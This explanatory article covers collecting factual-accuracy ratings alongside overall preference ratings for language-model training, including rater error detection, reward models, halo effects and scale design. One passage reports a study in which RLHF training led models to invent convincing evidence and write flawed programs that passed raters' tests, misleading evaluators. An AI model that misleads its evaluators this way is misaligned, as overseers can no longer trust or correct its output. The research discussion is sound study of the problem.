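# Rating factual accuracy separately from overall preference

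## What an overall preference rating asks, and what counts as factual accuracy

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge the models' answers. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them annotators, labellers or evaluators. Usually a rater gives a single judgment of an answer's general quality, called an overall preference rating. For an accuracy rating, the rater judges only whether the answer's statements are true, not its style or usefulness. Researchers separate the two because a single judgment doesn't reveal the rater's reasons. If a rater picks one answer over another, researchers can't tell from that choice whether the rater noticed a wrong date in the second paragraph.

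### From a rater's choice to a training signal

Overall preference ratings come in several formats. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed raters two answers at each turn of a conversation and asked for the "more helpful and honest" one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a scale of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had raters score each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the raters thought important.

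Overall preference ratings are noisy. When ten raters in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on about 63% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Overall comparisons are quick, though, which largely explains their use. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal writing, reports a median of 1.92 minutes for a comparison, against 4.73 minutes for a rubric (a list of criteria that the rater applies). The comparisons were also better at recovering quality differences that the researchers had built into the answers. By one estimate in the same study, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with answer length, which may reflect thoroughness in legal work or simply a preference for long answers.

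A rater's choice reaches the language model by way of a reward model, a second model that learns from the ratings to predict the score an answer would get. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine answers to the same prompt and broke each ranking into pairs. Their reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, *r*. Training adjusts these numbers until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible, under the rule

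$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. If answer A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

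No step in this chain checks whether an answer is true. If raters regularly choose polished answers with false dates, training rewards the polish without penalising the errors. Bai and colleagues describe how their own reward model scored two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other was a fluent but incorrect explanation of the Electoral College, which gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The reward model strongly favoured the fluent answer. The researchers had written that answer by hand, and the reward model had been trained only on text from language models, so the example may exaggerate how often this happens.

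How much truthfulness counts in an overall rating also depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when collecting training data, then reversed the order for their final evaluations. The later instructions still told raters to favour a much more helpful answer over one that was only slightly more truthful, except in high-stakes fields. That policy is defensible, but a single rating doesn't show whether a rater missed an error or noticed it and accepted it.

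### Accuracy, faithfulness, honesty and helpfulness

An answer is factually accurate when what it states matches the world at a given time. The definition specifies a time because facts can change. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, points out that a model can be consistent with everything in its training data and still be wrong about something that has changed since.

An answer is faithful if it agrees with a text the model was given, whether or not that text is true. Suppose a museum's leaflet lists the closing time as five o'clock, but the museum now closes at six. If a user asks a model to summarise the leaflet, the answer "The museum closes at five" is faithful but inaccurate.

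The reverse case causes more trouble in practice, because organisers often judge answers against a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the two standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a name or a date, is false. If the reference gives only the year of an event, an answer that gives the right year and adds the right day fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. Even the factual standard depends partly on the reference, since a true statement that contradicts a mistaken reference still counts as an error.

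*Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* (Sims, 2026) describes a test in which the start-up Oumi judged 91% of Google's AI-written search summaries accurate but found discrepancies between summaries and their cited pages in 56% of searches. If both figures cover the same searches, at least 47% of the summaries were accurate but did not match their cited pages. Oumi used AI tools to judge the summaries, and Google called the test flawed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

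The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. *HalluLens* reserves it for text that departs from the model's input or training data, while Valjakka and colleagues use it in their human labels for answers that are factually wrong. Raters told to "flag hallucinations" therefore have to guess which standard the organisers mean.

*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if it almost never states falsehoods, and honest if it states only what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They then pressure the model to say something else and record whether its statement changes. If a model believes a wrong date and states it, the model is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended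 to fall (−0.60).

A rater who sees only one answer cannot observe any of this. Ouyang and colleagues had no way to infer their model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. Rewarding true answers doesn't ensure honest ones either, because the two can differ, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues. Accuracy ratings measure truth, so a developer who cares about honesty needs a different test.

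Helpfulness depends on what the user needs. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the hypothetical example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. Every statement is true, yet a citizen who relies on the answer misses out on the scheme. The answer would still pass on accuracy, which is a good reason to collect accuracy ratings alongside overall ratings rather than in place of them.

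### Why a hurried rater skips accuracy

Raters can see an answer's tone, length and layout at a glance, but to check a date they don't already know, they have to leave the page, find a source and decide whether to trust it. Hosking and colleagues saw this difference in how well raters agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

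Organisers often do not want raters to check facts. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In an experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the researchers asked raters which answer was better and told them not to consult outside sources. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (December 2024), new guidance told Google's contractors not to skip questions outside their expertise but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note. Google replied, reasonably, that raters also give feedback on style and format, but a rating given under this guidance may be a reliable measure of format and not of factual accuracy.

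Raters miss some errors because they don't read the whole answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that 300 raters had to uncover the words with a mouse as they read. Raters often chose before they had finished reading. The words they skipped clustered towards the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16). Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than normal reading, so the exact amounts may not carry over to ordinary rating work. Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% of the words against 57%), which is a problem for anyone who relies on agreement as a quality check.

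When a rater does not check an answer's facts, the halo effect and the answer's assertiveness may influence the accuracy rating instead. The halo effect is the tendency of a general impression of an answer to pull every separate rating in the same direction, so that a rater who likes an answer also finds it accurate. Assertiveness is how confident an answer sounds, whatever its accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), warns that time pressure pushes raters towards surface features. It recommends rating specific dimensions separately when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses.

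### Two answers about the Suez Canal

An invented example makes the problem concrete. A user asks when the Suez Canal opened and when Egypt nationalised it. Answer A reads:

> The dates are clear-cut: the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and Egypt nationalised it in 1952. Here is the remarkable story behind them.
>
> - **Construction:** Ferdinand de Lesseps founded the company that built the canal. Digging began in 1859.
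> - **Route:** The canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It is about 250 kilometres long and has no locks. Its northern entrance lies at Port Said.
> - **Nationalisation:** Gamal Abdel Nasser announced the takeover.
> - **Recent history:** The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021.

Answer B is shorter:

> The canal opened in 1869 and Egypt nationalised it in 1956. Work on it began in 1859. It connects the Mediterranean with the Red Sea. The Suez Canal Company ran it until the nationalisation, which Nasser announced.

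Counting the errors requires first splitting the answers into atomic claims. An atomic claim states one proposition that a rater can check without reading the rest of the answer, so "has no locks" becomes "The Suez Canal has no locks". Answer A contains 10 such claims, not counting phrases like "remarkable story", which contain nothing to check. Two are main claims, because they answer the question, and one of those is wrong, because Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956. The other eight are minor, and one of those is also wrong, because the canal is about 193 kilometres long. Answer B contains 6 claims, all correct.

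A might win a vote because it looks organised, sounds confident, and gives more information. A careful rater will notice that the two responses give different years, but nothing on the screen shows which is right, and 1952 is plausible because army officers overthrew Egypt's king that year. The rater has even less reason to question A's figure for the canal's length, because B doesn't give one.

Factual precision, the share of an answer's checked claims that are supported, is 80% for A and 100% for B. This measure gives an error in the year of nationalisation the same weight as an error in the length of the canal, although the user asked about only one of these facts.

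Raters also make errors. Suppose a rater marks two claims in answer A as wrong, correctly for the year 1952 and mistakenly for the absence of locks. The detection rate, the share of real errors that the rater marks, is one in two, or 50%. The false alarm rate, the share of correct claims that the rater marks as wrong, is one in eight, or 12.5%. Organisers can work out these rates only where they already know which claims are correct, so they can hide known-answer items, whose correct labels they have settled in advance, among the ordinary work. Answer A could be one of these items.

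Organisers can collect a separate accuracy rating in three forms. With an accuracy scale, the rater scores the whole answer for truth alone, next to the overall rating. With marks in the text, the rater highlights the wrong words, which in answer A would be "1952" and "250 kilometres". With claim-by-claim checks, a person or a program splits the answer into atomic claims and the rater judges each one.

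## Finding out how much error overall ratings miss

To measure how much error an overall rating misses, researchers need both an overall score and a separate record of errors for the same answers. Hosking and colleagues collected both in 2023 for 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something.

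One group of crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, gave the overall scores from 1 to 5. A different group checked the same texts for ten types of error and answered yes or no for each. Three of the ten concern truth or consistency: factual errors, misrepresentations of the request (a failure of faithfulness) and self-contradictions. The others are refusals of reasonable requests, irrelevance, repetition, wrong formatting, bad grammar or spelling, harmful content, and claims to abilities a chatbot doesn't have.

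### Which errors lower the score

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of error takes off the overall score. It predicts the score of answer *i* as

$$\text{score}_i \approx b - \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\, e_{ij}$$

where *b* is the expected score of an answer without errors, and *e* is 1 if answer *i* contains error type *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is the number of points that the error costs when the other errors stay the same.

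Ordinary regression picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Hosking and colleagues used a variant called lasso, which also charges a penalty for the total size of the weights. In its usual form, lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\text{score}_i - b + \sum_j w_j e_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

with *n* the number of answers and α the strength of the penalty, which the researchers set at 0.01. The penalty shrinks every weight and sets the small ones to exactly zero, leaving a short list of error types that matter.

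Six of the ten error types stayed on the list. Refusals lowered the score by far the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered it, but much less. The list didn't change when the researchers left out each error type in turn and refitted the model.

The four zero weights are weak evidence of what raters care about, because those errors occurred in less than 1% of texts. If error types are unrelated to one another, the penalty lowers the weight of a type that occurs in a share *p* of answers by about α / *p*(1 − *p*) points. For *p* = 1%, that is one point on a five-point scale, so even a serious error could get a weight of zero. The penalty is roughly 0.2 points for factual errors, which the crowdworkers marked in about 6% of texts, and half a point for refusals, which they marked in about 2%. Since the penalty lowers the weight of refusals more, it can't explain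 why they ranked highest.

However, bad error labels could explain part of the gap. Raters agreed much more about refusals than about factual errors, and when labels are unreliable, a regression tends to underestimate how much an error lowers the overall rating.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested crowdworkers' error labels on 1,500 new answers. For some of the answers, they had instructed the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", in simple language, or in complex language. The crowdworkers marked errors without seeing these instructions, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves as a standard of comparison. They left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

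| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

If the researchers were right and their subset was typical, the last column gives the highest detection rate the crowdworkers could have reached. The true rate is lower if the crowdworkers marked some correct statements as errors. They marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. Complexity had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers marked.

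These crowdworkers answered a separate question about factual errors, with instructions to judge each type of error on its own and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They still missed most of the errors the researchers found. Asking about accuracy separately is therefore not enough to recover the errors that overall ratings miss.

One reason may be that raters spent little time on the task. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for every type of error on the list. Raters were told to search for information, but Hosking and colleagues don't report how many did.

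But a lack of searching can't be the whole explanation, because raters also missed errors they could have found on the screen. To see whether a summary misrepresents an article, a rater only has to compare the two. Crowdworkers marked such errors in 5.0% of answers produced without a hidden instruction, while the researchers marked them in 15.2%. For assertive answers, crowdworkers marked them in 2.6% and the researchers in 19.3%.

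The researchers' percentages come from small samples, with about 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious instruction, 12 out of 59 for no instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers is too large to be chance, but the researchers knew their own hypothesis and may have judged errors more strictly. They describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023, and current ones make different mistakes.

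More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Because the models differed in many other ways, Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that training on overall ratings makes models more assertive.

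### How a bad impression adds errors

Raters can also mark errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different request. A rater might see a request to summarise an article about a bank merger, followed by a summary of an article about football. Raters gave the mismatched answer the lower score in over 97% of cases, so they were paying attention.

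A mismatched answer should score badly on relevance, but its facts are no worse than before. Raters marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. This halo effect appeared in yes-or-no questions, and it can also distort accuracy scales, where ratings of different qualities often rise and fall together.

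Ordinary users seem to take similar shortcuts. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had encountered hallucinations said they spotted them mainly by their poor content quality. That works for clumsy answers, but it won't catch a wrong date in a polished one.

Checking for errors also affects the overall scores raters give. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check for errors and then give an overall score, while another group gave overall scores without ever seeing the error list. For almost every error type, the first group's scores were more closely correlated with the errors. The researchers call this priming, meaning that a rater who has just checked ten kinds of error gives them more weight.

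Priming may not be the only cause. The same people gave those error marks and scores, so a rater who disliked an answer could have marked it down on both. Either way, an organiser who wants to know what overall ratings miss should collect the scores from people who haven't seen the list.

### Raters with relevant skills

The crowdworkers were general readers in a hurry, so people who know the subject might catch more errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested programmers instead. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers sentence by sentence against accepted human answers and official documentation, which took about 216 hours. By their count, 52% of the ChatGPT answers contained incorrect information.

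Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight questions. They rated the correctness and usefulness of each answer and chose the one they preferred. They could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

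The programmers failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers, which was much better than the crowdworkers but still poor for people who had a code editor. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong, so picking among them at random would yield a wrong one about 62% of the time. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the difference between 77% and 62% could be chance.

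In interviews afterwards, ten of the twelve programmers named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. When asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but twelve people are too few to rule one out.

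In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to find by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

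For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on public votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the way their raters checked code. Raters approved more answers after training in all three setups, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wen and colleagues report how often raters approved wrong answers, and subtracting those figures from 100% gives the detection rates:

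| Setup | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, reward from public votes | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The raters put similar effort into judging both models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for each and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

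Researchers dispute whether ordinary training would have this effect. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training setup had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either.

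The criticism is strong enough that the drop in detection shouldn't count as evidence about ordinary training. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with human raters. The criticism also doesn't affect the detection rates measured before training. In the reading task, raters paid to look only for correctness approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. They had three minutes, which is far too short to read a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they mostly had to judge the argument by how it sounded.

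### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies test some of these findings, often with small samples. None uses current models to repeat the 2023 regression of overall scores on factual errors.

Several studies found that people still miss errors in convincing answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Trust in chatbots made participants more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

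Subject experts also miss errors when they haven't been told what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers to scholarly questions, experts rarely caught invented citation details on their own, and one did so only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. When experts had a structured list of errors, specific kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also had a list but still missed most factual errors, so a list probably helps most when the rater already knows the field.

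*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by contrast, provides evidence that overall preferences can follow correctness. In this 2026 study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, eight people compared 96 pairs of conversations and rated 39 pairs equally good. In 41 of the remaining 57 pairs, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that an automatic correctness score also favoured. But these raters could see the source text, which raters of chatbot answers usually can't, and a language model had produced the correctness scores.

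*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 cases from real conversations and found only 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most errors. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. These numbers are too small to give a rate, but they show why the mix of requests matters. If users mostly ask for advice or recipes, factual errors can have little effect on overall ratings even when raters notice every one.

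### Running the regression on one's own ratings

An organiser who already has overall scores needs error labels for the same answers. These should come from different people who have enough time and access to sources, and marking an error should not create extra work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing labels suggested by an AI system accepted more wrong ones when they had to correct every label they rejected.

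False alarms distort the result more than missed errors do. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, each error lowers the score by one point, and the checkers mark only 4 answers as wrong. If all 4 marks are right, the other 96 answers still contain 16 errors, but the marked answers score an average of 0.83 points lower than the rest, fairly close to the true one-point effect. If only 2 of the 4 marks are right, the difference shrinks to 0.31 points, and factual errors seem to matter much less than they do.

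The precision of the weight depends more on the number of errors than on the number of answers. For a yes-or-no error, the standard error of the weight is roughly σ / √(*n p*(1 − *p*)), where σ is the spread of scores that the regression leaves unexplained. For planning, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) gives a base rate of about 20%, with 157 of 800 answers in real conversations conflicting with the facts. With 800 answers, a rate of 20% and σ of one point, the organiser can estimate how much an error lowers the score to within about 0.17 points. At a rate of 1%, the margin is about 0.7 points, which is too wide to be useful. An organiser with few errors should collect more answers on topics where the model often fails.

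The regression also needs to include other features that might sway raters, such as length, lists, bold text and assertiveness. If wrong answers tend to be longer and raters like long answers, leaving length out makes errors appear to lower ratings less than they do. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French public website where users compare two anonymous answers. It separates differences between models from differences among answers by the same model. This matters because a strong model may both write longer answers and make fewer errors. Adding a variable for each model to the regression controls for such differences between models.

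When the ratings are choices between two answers, the organiser can use the rule that reward models use, replacing each answer's score *r* with a weighted sum of its errors and other features. If they are scores, ordinary regression is a sensible starting point, since lasso can drop a rare error from the model even if that error lowers scores a lot. The organiser should report each weight with its uncertainty and how often the error occurred.

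### Not noticing an error and not minding it

A low weight for factual errors has two very different explanations. Suppose raters notice a share *d* of the errors, and each noticed error costs *c* points. The regression then finds a weight of about

$$w = d \times c$$

A weight of 0.2 could mean that raters notice one error in five and take off a full point for it, or that they notice every error and take off only 0.2 points for each. The overall scores are the same on average in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two.

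An organiser can separate the two by giving the same answers to two new groups of raters and pointing out the errors to only one group. If the two groups' scores hardly differ, raters don't mind the errors much, but if the informed group's scores are much lower, the original raters probably hadn't noticed the errors. Pointing out an error can make it seem more important, so the difference is likely to overstate *c*. A gentler method is to ask raters after they have given their scores whether they saw any errors, and compare the scores of those who did with those who didn't.

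The available evidence suggests that overall ratings miss errors in large part because raters don't notice them. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had no reason to overlook errors on purpose, and most of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study said correctness decided their preferences. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who learned from search results that a model's answers were inaccurate rated the model lower, although the researchers suggest that the effort of reading the results may have contributed to the lower ratings.

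In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked participants directly whether explanations of an AI agent's behaviour contained hallucinations. They found no significant link between real and perceived hallucinations and concluded that participants couldn't detect them. Their estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, so a strong link is still possible.

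Some raters notice errors and accept them, and they may be right to. For example, a buyer reading a product description cares about a wrong screen size but probably not about a slightly wrong founding date for the manufacturer.

The remedy depends on the cause. Raters who don't notice errors need more time, better sources or a narrower task. If raters notice errors but don't mind them, extra fact-checking costs more and barely changes the overall scores. An organiser who cares more about accuracy than those raters do has to change the instructions, or collect accuracy ratings and decide separately how much they should count.

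## Adding an accuracy scale beside the overall rating

The easiest way to collect accuracy ratings is to add an accuracy scale to the form that raters already fill in, so that nobody has to read the answer twice. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar in 2022. Their raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and also answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it made up information in tasks that supplied a text to work from. That label measured faithfulness to the text more than factual accuracy, and it didn't record how many details an answer made up.

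### Nvidia's correctness scale

The chip maker Nvidia has published the instructions behind its HelpSteer datasets, so outsiders can see what its accuracy scale measures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 raters score some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is an overall preference rating under another name, since the guidelines define it as how useful and helpful "the overall response is". The correctness scale has these anchors, in shortened form:

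| Score | Description of the answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | Completely correct, with no necessary details missing |
| 3 | Mostly correct, with a little missing but nothing misleading or made up |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information |
| 1 | Mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Completely wrong, or irrelevant to the request |

Only part of the correctness rating concerns truth. In one worked example in the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. The first answer only repeats a true statement from the passage's opening sentence, and it gets 1 for correctness because it leaves out nearly everything. An answer to the wrong question would get 0 even if it were true.

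The anchors also treat small and large errors alike. Answer A about the Suez Canal gives the wrong year and the wrong length, and it scores 2. If only the length were wrong, a rater who followed the anchors strictly would still have to give it 2, because a 3 allows nothing misleading.

Candidates took an English test and a training course that ended with 35 sample answers to score. But only one rater scored each answer in the finished dataset, so nobody could measure how far raters agreed. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same anchors but had at least three raters per answer, with two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Agreement on correctness was initially 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 after the organisers clarified borderline cases, reviewed the work and removed unreliable raters, and to 0.79 after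 they dropped the answers raters still disagreed on. They excluded about half of the ratings they collected.

This filtering removes careless work, but it can also remove the rating of the one person who caught an error. Suppose two raters give an answer 4 for helpfulness, and a third looks up a date, finds it wrong and gives 1. Because the scores differ so much, two more raters are added, who don't check the date and also give 4. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, so the final score would be 4 and the data would contain no sign of the error.

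### Wording the question

A cleaner question asks only about truth: "Leaving aside style, length and usefulness, how accurate are the statements in this answer?" Missing information then gets a question of its own. The anchors can follow the number and seriousness of the errors, as in this untested illustration:

| Score | Errors the rater found |
|---|---|
| 4 | None |
| 3 | Errors in minor claims only |
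| 2 | One main claim wrong, the others right |
| 1 | Several main claims wrong, at least one right |
| 0 | Every main claim wrong |
| Cannot tell | The rater couldn't check the main claims |
| Nothing to check | The answer makes no factual claims |

Answer A now scores 2, or 3 if only the canal's length is wrong, and answer B scores 4. Concrete anchors matter most in the middle of the scale. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), people who rate the same thing twice are more consistent at the extremes than in the middle.

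Raters need a "cannot tell" option because a rater who is forced to choose will often guess. Suppose 30 of 100 answers contain an error, and a rater can check only 50 of the answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. If the rater catches those 15 and marks all the unchecked answers accurate, 85 answers look accurate when only 70 are. With a "cannot tell" option, the rater reports 35 accurate answers out of 50 checked, which is the correct 70%. This figure is correct only because the checked answers have the same error rate as the rest. In practice, errors may be more common in claims that are hard to check, so the organiser should pass the "cannot tell" answers to someone better equipped to check them rather than discard them.

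HelpSteer2's form has a confidence question with a "Not confident/Unsure" box for raters who can't verify key information, but they still have to enter a score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a better use of such a box. When raters had low confidence in a choice between two reports, the organisers sent the pair out for rating again.

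Some organisers remove the neutral option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. That is reasonable for preferences, since a rater can usually find some reason to like one answer more. It doesn't work for facts, because a rater can't tell whether "1952" is right by looking at it harder.

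### What a correlation of 0.94 can mean

In the HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of the unrounded correlation). Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this to only 73.0%.

In HelpSteer2 the correlation rose to 0.943. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all answers had become coherent, so factual accuracy was the main remaining difference between good and bad ones. The rise may also have statistical causes. The 2024 answers varied more in quality (the standard deviation of helpfulness rose from 0.98 to 1.27), and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. Combining several raters' scores also removes some random noise.

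A high correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores has at least three possible explanations. Accuracy may make a response more helpful, since a wrong answer is seldom much use. There may be a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression of the response influences the correctness score. Or the two definitions may overlap, as they do here, because leaving out half of what the user asked for lowers both scores.

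A rough calculation shows that raters' mistakes on the two scales are probably related. If mistakes on one scale were independent of mistakes on the other, the observed correlation would be

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_h R_c}$$

where *R* is the reliability of the helpfulness and correctness scores, meaning the share of their variation that isn't noise. Two HelpSteer2 raters agree at about 0.79 on either scale. The standard formula for an average of three raters then gives

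$$R = \frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, their observed correlation couldn't exceed about 0.92 unless raters' mistakes on the two scales were related. It is 0.943. The filtering probably inflated agreement, which would make the real ceiling even lower. But related mistakes don't prove a halo effect, because a rater who overlooks a wrong date will score the answer too high on correctness and, reasonably, on helpfulness as well.

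Essay marking has the same problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), trained human raters' scores for different qualities of an essay had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, mostly because good writers are good at several things. After allowing for the quality of the essay and the strictness of the rater, the estimated correlations for the same raters were 0.00 to 0.26 under one way of setting up the calculation and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Because theleftover correlation depends on the setup, an organiser can't diagnose a halo effect by comparing such a figure with one from another study.

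*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that separate rating scales capture some distinct information. The study analysed data from 1,396 people who chose among chatbot answers and then scored their chosen answer on seven qualities, including "factual and informative". Models that scored well on one quality tended to score well on all. Even after the researchers removed this shared part, people who cared more about a particular quality gave higher ratings to the models that others had found strong on it. Longer answers seemed more factual to readers, while the density of numbers and names made little difference. Factuality ratings therefore reflect more than general approval, but they measure how factual an answer seems rather than how accurate it is.

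### Separating a halo effect from a real one

The most direct test is to change one property of an answer and leave the rest alone. An organiser could write four versions of the Suez Canal answer, giving the year as either 1956 or 1952, and using either plain text or bold headings with a confident opening. Each rater would see only one version. If the polished versions get higher accuracy scores than the plain ones with the same claims, the difference is a halo effect. If changing 1956 to 1952 lowers the helpfulness score, accuracy affects helpfulness ratings. If changing the year affects neither score, the raters probably missed the error.

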